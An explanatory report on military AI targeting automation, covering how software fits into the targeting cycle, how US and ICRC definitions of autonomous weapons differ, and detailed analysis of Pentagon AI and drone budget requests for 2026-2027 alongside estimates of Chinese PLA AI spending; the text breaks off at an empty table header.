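# Military AI spending and the pressure to automate targeting

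## What is targeting automation?

Targeting automation is the use of software to do any part of finding, identifying, choosing, assigning or striking military targets. At one end, a program draws boxes around vehicles in drone footage so that an analyst does not have to watch all of it. At the other end, a weapon patrols an area and attacks whatever matches a stored description, without anyone approving each strike.

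Some automated targeting systems are decades old. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, dates from the late 1980s (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2025). Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns to recognise objects from examples instead of following fixed rules, and they are spreading quickly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, identifies the rapid integration of AI into targeting as a current trend in military investment. States that see one another as rivals in AI have an extra reason to hurry, and critics fear that they will field targeting systems before anyone knows how well the systems work.

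### One targeting cycle, step by step

Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The names differ between forces, but the work consists of detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, assigning a weapon, striking, and assessing the result. Suppose a surveillance drone is filming a road forty kilometres behind a front line, and a truck carrying a rocket launcher has just pulled in under some trees.

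In the first step, detection, a program scans drone video of a road and flags a warm, vehicle-sized shape that was not there an hour earlier. People chose the road and sent the drone, and their guess about where to look limits what the software can find.

An image-recognition model compares the shape with what it learned in training and returns a label and a score, such as "rocket launcher, 87 per cent". The score reflects how well the image fits the label. It does not show whether the truck is a lawful target, or even whether the training examples included the lorries that local farmers drive. An analyst looks at the image, requests data from a second sensor if there is time, and checks the location against other intelligence.

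Much of the American software for these early steps sits in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir. Every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function, already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Pentagon (the US defence department), demonstrated Maven in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Maven picked out possible targets and queued them for commanders to consider. According to the broadcaster KTVZ, Stanley said the older arrangement took eight or nine separate systems, and "humans were literally moving detections left and right". Palantir had an interest in showing its product at its best, but the remark suggests that much of what the software replaces at this stage is copying data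 from one screen to another.

The truck is now one entry on a list, and someone must decide whether to attack it. Software can rank the list. In an example reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a Pentagon official said staff might give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system, the kind of model behind chatbots, and ask it to set priorities while taking account of where aircraft are. The official would not confirm or deny that anyone works this way now. A ranking does not settle whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, or whether the rules for the operation allow the strike. The ICRC holds that, under the law of war, commanders and combatants must make these judgments themselves and remain accountable for them.

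Assigning a weapon to a target resembles a scheduling problem. A program can compare range, fuel, munitions and flight time, then propose, for example, a jet ten minutes away rather than an artillery battery that is out of range. An officer accepts or changes the match and gives the order.

During the strike, software may time the shot and steer the weapon in its last seconds. A person fires the weapon and, with some weapons, can still call off the attack after firing. Afterwards, a program can compare images taken before and after the strike and mark the launcher as destroyed. People decide whether to strike again, and they have to find out who else was nearby, which overhead images may not show.

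Under current procedures, a person starts each of these actions, but that may change. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, in which AI systems could start some steps under human supervision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

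### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Nearly all the software in the truck example belongs to decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave the order to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An officer using a decision-support system chooses to attack a particular truck, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon's sensors determine which truck it hits.

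The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In the January 2023 version, an autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Under this definition, a weapon counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and can override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) still describes the operator as a person. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported.

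The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may search for, track, identify and prioritize targets, time its fire and home in, so long as the operator keeps control of the selection. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting a model of tank is not enough, because the weapon could then attack any tank of that model it encountered.

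The Washington think tank CSIS, writing before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointed out that the US directive on autonomous weapons did not ban them and, contrary to common belief, did not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Allied wording is hardly more exact. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from a British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles.

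The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when a sensor reading fits a general "target profile", such as the heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where, according to ICRC (2026).

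Landmines show how much the choice of definition can matter. An anti-vehicle mine can go off weeks after a soldier arms it and leaves, whether the vehicle that triggers it is a tank or a bus. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since its definition does not depend on AI. The Pentagon's definition seems to fit mines as well, but its directive expressly excludes them. A state whose only such weapons were mines would therefore have autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, but none that a policy like the American one would govern.

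The two approaches agree on more than this suggests. Both cover the rapid-fire guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and both exclude missiles that merely home in on a target someone has already chosen. Critics cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the US definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The objection is fair if the definition is read alone, but US policy answers most of it by excluding mines and putting semi-autonomous weapons in a separate category. The ICRC reports that armed forces now generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, with mines as a harmful exception.

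Simmons-Edler and colleagues would sort systems differently, with extra oversight for any military system that needs machine learning to function and that contributes to the use of lethal force, even if only by advising. Their test excludes simple mines but includes Maven, which appears in their table of examples. It usefully covers software that shapes a lethal decision without carrying it out, but it also groups a list on a screen with a drone carrying a warhead, and these can fail in quite different ways. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap and would update the Pentagon's definitions without replacing them.

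How a system is classified affects the review it needs under the 2023 directive. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as supervised local defence against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, but they must still pass testing. The directive covers only weapons, so a program that only ranks targets appears to fall outside it, even if a strike depends heavily on the ranking.

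### Where the line blurs

If a decision-support system proposes 120 targets in an hour and one officer has to rule on them all, the officer has thirty seconds for each. That is enough time to see that the box on the screen contains a vehicle, but hardly enough to find out how old the image is or whether a family has moved into the house next door. The software may then have effectively chosen the targets, even though a person formally chose each one.

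How often this happens is in dispute. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The British defence institute RUSI warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that where people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the technology may come to drive human decisions, even with tight safeguards. By contrast, Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), an essay on the American campaign against Iran, calls the idea that officers approve strikes in seconds a persistent misunderstanding and argues that human judgment remains central to targeting. Settling the dispute would take records of how long reviewers spent on each proposal, what information they had, and how many proposals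 they turned down.

One answer to this problem is to slow the system down. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the moment an autonomous weapon is used, and that some systems may have to run at human speed. An armed force that bought the software to act faster will not want to do this.

The other blurred case is a drone that finishes its flight without its operator. The operator steers it by radio and marks a truck on the video screen. A kilometre from the target, jamming cuts the link, and onboard software keeps the drone pointed at the truck. By both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. But if the truck passes behind a barn, a similar one comes out on the far side, and the software locks on to it, the same drone running the same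 code attacks something that no one selected. The earlier version of the Pentagon's directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft not select new targets after losing its link. Testing is needed to show whether a drone can meet this requirement, because that depends on how reliably its software can tell the marked truck from others.

Crew procedures can also affect how a weapon is classified. The Pentagon counts some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile might find something else if fired into a crowded strait. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before they dive, can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes. For these weapons, a single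 label for the whole weapon is of little use in describing a particular attack.

### Verification, automation bias and the security dilemma

Verification, in the broad sense, is all the testing and evaluation meant to show that a system works as required under the conditions of its use. The conditions matter most. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. For weapons under the directive, the Pentagon requires evidence of performance in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

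Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the case of a commander who defers to faulty planning advice from an AI system. The bias weakens human review, the main safeguard of a decision-support system, because an officer who almost always agrees with the system provides little check on its proposals.

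A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a war or an advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see the conditions for a security dilemma in military AI, because no one knows how much the technology will matter in battle and policymakers may overestimate its importance for fear of investing too little.

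The suspicion that rivalry leads to poorly tested targeting systems depends on three assumptions. The first is that rivalry increases what states spend on targeting automation. The second is that this spending puts systems into the hands of units, since budgets also pay for research that never leaves the laboratory. The third is that the hurry to adopt systems lowers the standard of verification they meet before use. Any of these can be false. A state can spend heavily but field systems slowly, or put some of the money into better test ranges. A state that tests badly may do so because it is already at war or wants to save money.

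## How much is the United States spending on military AI?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. By early December Congress had enacted none of that funding. Actual spending on military AI is much smaller than the request. It is hard to total because the budget spreads it across drones, data centres and ordinary software contracts.

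After an administration requests money for the Pentagon, House and Senate committees write their own versions of the spending bills. The Pentagon gets money only when both chambers pass the same bill and it becomes law. Congress normally funds the Pentagon through yearly appropriations, known as discretionary funding. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon also asked for $350 billion in mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. All of the $102.5 billion was part of that $350 billion request.

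### Figures for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomy a dedicated budget line in its fiscal 2026 request, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Maven, which began in 2017, and the AI programmes of the early 2020s therefore drew on other parts of the budget, so any total for those years depends on which programmes one counts.

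The 2026 budget line was $13.4 billion, and about nine-tenths of it was for vehicles: $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for maritime platforms, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Software and integration accounted for $1.2 billion. The Pentagon labelled only $200 million as AI and automation technologies. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* describes the same $13.4 billion as money for autonomous systems and lists a separate $3.1 billion for defences against drones.

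| Fiscal year | Amount | Status | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with some software |
| 2026 | $3.1 billion | Requested | Counter-drone defences |
| 2026 | $225.9 million | Enacted | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | Requested, all through reconciliation | Drones, counter-drone defences, logistics, computing and AI projects |
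| 2027 | $58.5 billion | Requested | AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for computing that is also in the $102.5 billion |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested, nearly all through reconciliation | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group; overlaps with the $102.5 billion |

The 2027 total of $102.5 billion is almost eight times the 2026 request of $13.4 billion, but it covers more. It includes $46 billion for computing, which has no counterpart in the 2026 figure, and $14.4 billion for counter-drone defences, which the Pentagon counted separately the year before. Without these and two smaller AI items, the 2027 total is $39.2 billion, about three times the 2026 request. Leaving out the $17.9 billion for logistics, personnel and training as well reduces the increase to about 60 per cent.

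Even that comparison is rough, because the ordinary 2027 budget contains other drone programmes and the Pentagon describes the drone money as a multi-year investment, so some of it may be for later years. The growth rate also compares budget requests rather than actual spending.

Much military AI software does not appear under an AI heading in the budget. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands buy most of their software tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. A separate appropriation for software is still a limited pilot. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the armed forces and would gain from the extra funding that the article calls for, but the description of the accounts does not depend on that. The war with Iran drained those accounts in 2026. A headquarters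 could therefore have struggled to pay for AI software in the same year that the Pentagon requested a record sum for AI.

Money is also difficult to trace after Congress has approved it. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its ninth audit, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

### What the $102.5 billion would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the Pentagon's request under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The first five rows below make up the $53.6 billion drone initiative, which the Pentagon calls Drone Dominance.

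| Item | Request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed systems for use in the air, on land, at sea and under water |
| Counter-drone defences | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and fixed and mobile protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and interfaces that let uncrewed systems work together |
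| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and other computing capacity |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI "pace setting projects" | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

Collaborative autonomy receives about 8 per cent of the drone money. It includes work on "intent-based tasking", in which an operator sets a goal and software works out the individual tasks. The Pentagon plans to test this software on real systems while still developing it. Logistics would receive three times as much as collaborative autonomy, since thousands of drones need storage, transport and somewhere to launch from.

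The computing request is nearly as large as the whole drone initiative. The Pentagon now buys clusters of AI processors piecemeal, which it calls inefficient and unsustainable. It wants government-owned computing that all the services can share, with regional centres near the combatant commands and smaller containerised units for use in the field. The request is split between $29.5 billion in a general equipment line of the defence secretary's office, $12.3 billion in operating funds and $4.2 billion in a procurement line under the programme's own name. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers only the last of these, which makes up less than a tenth of the request and had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

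The Pentagon has revealed almost nothing about the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence, except that the money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The $500 million for pace setting projects supports the AI strategy that the Pentagon adopted in January 2026.

The Pentagon says it needs the pace-setting projects to stay ahead of adversaries. For drones, officials cite recent wars as well as competition with other states. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told DefenseScoop that American forces needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight with drones cheaply and in large numbers. A military could learn that lesson without believing it was in a race, so the size of the drone budget is weak evidence that rivalry in AI is driving the spending.

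### How much of the request is for targeting?

None of the eight items is labelled "targeting". Collaborative autonomy comes closest, because software that divides tasks among a group of drones may also divide targets among them. All of collaborative autonomy, the classified line and the pace-setting projects add up to $7.4 billion, or about 7 per cent of the request. This is a high estimate of spending on targeting, since some of the projects concern factories and maintenance.

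Adding every uncrewed system that the Pentagon wants to buy would raise the total to about $24 billion. The drone initiative includes one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode. But a pilot can steer such a drone by video all the way to the target, without software helping to choose the target. The published breakdown does not show how many of the drones would have onboard target recognition.

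The $17.9 billion for logistics, personnel and training has no direct connection with targeting. The remaining $60.4 billion, for computing and counter-drone defences, is harder to classify. A data centre can train a model to recognise rocket launchers or to predict when a lorry will need new brakes. Counter-drone systems must find and identify small, fast objects, often with little time for a person to decide, so part of the counter-drone money would pay for targeting automation. The targets would be other machines, however, and the Pentagon does not separate the cost of the software from the cost of the interceptors.

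The table also leaves out the Maven Smart System, the best-known American targeting software. The trade publication MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including the $46 billion for computing. The other $12.5 billion covers a wide range of work, including Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data among the services. Maven's share is not shown separately. The software most important to targeting today would quite possibly cost a small fraction of what the Pentagon wants for storing and moving drones.

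Judging by public figures, the Pentagon wanted to spend at least a few billion dollars on software closely related to targeting. Describing the whole $102.5 billion as money for machines that choose targets would be a serious exaggeration.

### The autonomous warfare group and the planned command

Most of the drone money would pass through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team created in 2025. It succeeded Replicator, a Biden administration programme to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much. The entire $53.6 billion drone initiative is in the group's research and development line. The other $1 billion or so presumably came from the ordinary budget request.

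Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the military services would carry out many of the programmes. He called the group a "pathfinder" that tries out companies' systems and gives them feedback. Whitney defended the use of research money, arguing that drones change within weeks and the Pentagon should therefore buy them in small, changing batches. The research budget line would pay for more than laboratory work, including leased warehouses and $16.9 billion of equipment.

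The group would receive just under 4 per cent of the US defence budget, or $54.6 billion out of $1.45 trillion. Some reports use a total of $1.5 trillion, which makes the share slightly smaller. A figure of 15 per cent has also circulated, but it is wrong. It may come from dividing $54.6 billion by the $350 billion reconciliation request, which gives between 15 and 16 per cent.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with some of the powers the services have to buy equipment and manage personnel. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. The Pentagon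 is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, but the officials planning it wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not act. They are going ahead with the organisation although Congress has not approved most of the money the Pentagon wanted for autonomous systems.

### The dispute over reconciliation

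Hurst argued for reconciliation by saying that the Pentagon wanted the money for one-time increases and needed flexibility about when to commit it. Congress had already used reconciliation in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

Some Republican senators supported higher defence spending but disliked providing it through reconciliation. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that companies expand production when they expect steady orders, which a single payment cannot guarantee. They called a request to start multi-year munitions contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms". When Congress misses its deadline, it often passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous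 year's appropriations but not programmes funded by reconciliation. The committee also noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after the law passed, which weakens the argument that reconciliation is the quick way to buy drones.

Reconciliation can also leave Congress with less control over details. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law provided money for broad purposes and specific weapons without the usual report linking each provision to a budget line. If Congress funded the drone initiative the same way, outsiders would find it even harder to work out how much went to targeting software.

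The proposal was in trouble by early summer. On 9 June Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said they doubted that the Senate would pass another defence reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). Trump responded by demanding that Republicans pass it immediately. Three days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department might give up some expensive traditional weapons to protect drone purchases if the bill failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

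Meanwhile, the House Appropriations Committee's ordinary defence spending bill, *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), included $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group and $1.4 billion for a task force on counter-drone defences. The full committee approved the bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27, as it announced in *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026).

By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had released bills, all close to the $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding that the Pentagon wanted. McDougall (2026) found in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* that none included the $350 billion. Republicans were discussing a much smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon. That money would mainly have replaced munitions and met other needs arising from the Iran war, leaving little for AI.

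At an army convention on 14 October, Hegseth made another appeal, this time for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. He spoke of buying one-way attack drones by the hundreds of thousands, and later by the million. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request, but notes that the request does not settle whether the two are the same money. The $53.6 billion was also a reconciliation request for much the same purpose, so adding the two figures would probably count most of the money twice.

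The November midterm elections made the bill even less likely to pass. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027, so Republicans had only the last weeks of the old session to pass it on their own. In *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026), McDougall judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option and reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. Hegseth still called for "$350 billion at a minimum", and Trump renewed his demand on 12 November. In *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, Rainey (2026) described the full request as unlikely to succeed, with some Pentagon officials reportedly working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

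A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He added that any bill still possible would have to be smaller and deal with the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress enacted $1.01 trillion for the Pentagon in fiscal 2026, including $152 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law. It enacted $225.9 million for the autonomous warfare group. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 3 September Congress had passed neither a 2027 defence authorization act, which sets policy and approves programmes, nor a 2027 defence appropriations act, which provides the money. Fiscal 2027 began without a full-year appropriation, and in mid-November the Senate's spending bill was still a draft for committee use (Senate Appropriations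 Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

The Senate draft keeps part of the reconciliation request by moving nearly $69 billion into the ordinary budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The total stays almost exactly where the Pentagon had set it, so other programmes have to get less money. For example, the committee would pay for several ships in instalments to free money for munitions.

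Little of the $69 billion appears to be for AI. Multi-year munitions contracts take $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defence project $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, far less than the $46 billion the Pentagon wanted for computing alone. The autonomous warfare group would receive an additional $3 billion, which the committee wants to spread across the military services.

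Either the House or the Senate amount would cut the group's $54.6 billion request by more than nine-tenths. Even so, the House's $1 billion is more than four times what the group received in 2026, and the Senate's additional $3 billion is more than 13 times the 2026 amount. The Pentagon might also try to make up some of the difference with money from other weapons, as Michael suggested in June, though Congress would have a say in that too.

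## How much are China and other states spending, and how can anyone tell?

Anyone can follow the American defence budget line by line, but China publishes only one total a year (1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.7 billion, for 2026, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*), with little detail on where the money goes and no figure for AI. Analysts therefore work from sources such as calls for bids, contract awards, company patents and articles by military engineers.

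The estimate still in circulation puts AI spending by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, at more than $1.6 billion a year. It is based on purchases made in 2020, and most of it is extrapolation.

### How CSET arrived at $1.6 billion

The number comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones.

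The researchers searched the names of these contracts for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 matches. They threw out 180 that had little to do with AI, since a search for "learning" also turns up military education. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. They then treated the share of contracts as a guide to the share of money. The PLA was spending about $86 billion of its official $209 billion budget on equipment, so the calculation was:

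$86 billion × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

Only 205 of the 343 notices included a price. The cheapest contract was $1,300 for an alarm detection system, the most expensive was $3 million for a platform to manage drone data, and the average was $240,000. The priced contracts total about $49 million, so the annual estimate is more than thirty times the spending the researchers could see.

CSET calls $1.6 billion a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much AI work is paid for as research. But counting contracts rather than their value can also make the estimate too high. If a navy signs 98 contracts for ships and spare parts and two for AI software at $240,000 each, AI accounts for 2 per cent of its contracts but a tiny fraction of its spending. The estimate also depends on whose contracts are counted. State-owned companies and research institutes awarded most of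 the contracts in the sample. Among the PLA's own service branches, about one contract in twenty was related to AI, which would have produced an estimate of $4.3 billion.

CSET took its upper figure from its own earlier analysis, which put China's defence-related AI research in 2018 at no more than $2.7 billion and possibly much less. This figure and the lower one do not form a proper range, because the lower one covers equipment rather than research. The evidence supports little more than CSET's looser conclusion that China was spending in the low billions of dollars.

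CSET also judged Chinese spending to be roughly level with American spending. Analyses of US budgets for 2020 found between $800 million and $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so a fair comparison includes both American figures. Their total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, somewhat more than CSET's figures for China.

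Two later CSET studies draw on many more AI-related documents, but neither uses them to estimate a new annual total. Repeating the 2020 calculation with China's official budget for 2025, and with the 42.4 per cent that China reported spending on equipment in 2024, gives about $2 billion. This estimate adjusts only for budget growth. AI's share of purchases has probably risen too, and outsiders do not know by how much.

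### Newer notices and the search for targets

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the notices using keywords and a language model, and defined AI broadly enough to include autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and data labelling. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million over the two years, or about $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average. Even if the unpriced contracts cost as much on average, all the published contracts would total less than $400 million a year.

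Purchases appear to be growing. The number of notices published from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, although the study reports 16 per cent. Their value rose by 12.5 per cent. Full years cannot be compared because a set of notices from early 2023 is missing. The increase could also reflect the PLA publishing a larger share of its contracts in 2024 rather than buying more.

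Award notices contain little information about what a product is for, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied the requests for proposals that the PLA issues before awarding contracts. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese.

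Many of the requests were for targeting automation, mostly for the early steps of the targeting cycle, which are finding, identifying and tracking an object. The PLA wanted software to track ships by combining readings from different sensors, and to detect submarines from underwater sound. Other requests were for ways to help missiles distinguish their targets from background clutter, or to measure damage to buildings from drone images. One described a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In CSET's 2020 sample, by contrast, target recognition drew less interest than vehicles, intelligence or maintenance.

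The researchers found no requests for major weapon systems. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out prototypes. A request shows what some part of the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether a company delivered it or whether any unit uses it. The Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, so some of the requests about space may have concerned surveillance.

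Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by purpose, because many were vague or served several purposes. Their study is good evidence that the PLA is trying to buy targeting software, but it cannot show how much the PLA spends on such software. Other researchers will also find the study hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not give references to individual requests, citing the sensitivity of the documents.

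### Secrecy, civilian firms and prices

About a quarter of the procurement records in the 2020 sample were confidential or secret. CSET could count them, but it used only public contracts to analyze AI purchases. If the PLA has an equivalent of Maven, its contract is unlikely to be among notices worth $250,000 each.

Estimates of PLA spending also leave out work that the PLA does not pay for. A company that develops image recognition for shops or factories can sell a version to the PLA for much less than the technology cost to create. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 organisations that had won at least two AI-related contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, though the largest suppliers were still mostly state-owned firms and institutes with old ties to the military.

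Language models are an extreme case because the PLA can use one without paying to train it. Probasco and colleagues found requests to install models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

Civilian investment is much larger. ChinaTechNews's *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That money paid for AI of every kind, so it would be a mistake to count it as military spending. But given investment on this scale, a low figure for PLA purchases is poor evidence of weak capabilities.

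Prices make even China's total military spending hard to estimate. The official budget for 2025 was about $246.5 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China spent about $336 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London puts it at $341 billion. The Pentagon's estimates are 32 to 63 per cent above the official budget. CSIS explains that the official budget leaves out some military research, parts of the space programme and the paramilitary police, but includes disaster relief and benefits for retired senior officers. The omitted spending could easily include some AI research.

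All these figures convert yuan into dollars at market rates, although soldiers and many goods cost less in China. CSIS cites a 2024 study by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham that adjusted for prices sector by sector and reached about $471 billion for 2024, some 1.4 times the amount at market rates. No single adjustment would work for AI, because Chinese programmers may earn less than American ones, but imported AI chips are not cheaper for Chinese buyers.

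A more contentious method is to value China's weapons at what they would have cost the United States. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, used it to estimate that China bought $158 billion worth of military equipment of all kinds in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). China's own figures imply roughly $100 billion a year.

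Pricing Chinese weapons at American costs helps to compare what each side gets, but it is a poor measure of what China pays. If American shipyards raised their prices, the estimate for China would rise even if China bought nothing more. A lead of $6 billion is also only 4 per cent of the total, which is small for an estimate that depends on matching thousands of Chinese products with American equivalents.

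### Russia, Ukraine, Israel and others

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest that SIPRI (2026) has recorded. $1.6 billion is about one dollar in every 1,800 of that total. Militaries everywhere spend most of their money on things like personnel, fuel, buildings and conventional weapons, so even a rapid rise in AI spending could be invisible in a national total.

The table below gives SIPRI's figures for whole military budgets in 2025. SIPRI does not break them down by technology, so they don't show what any of these states spends on AI. Changes are adjusted for inflation.

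| State | Military spending, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Where the money goes, or why it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
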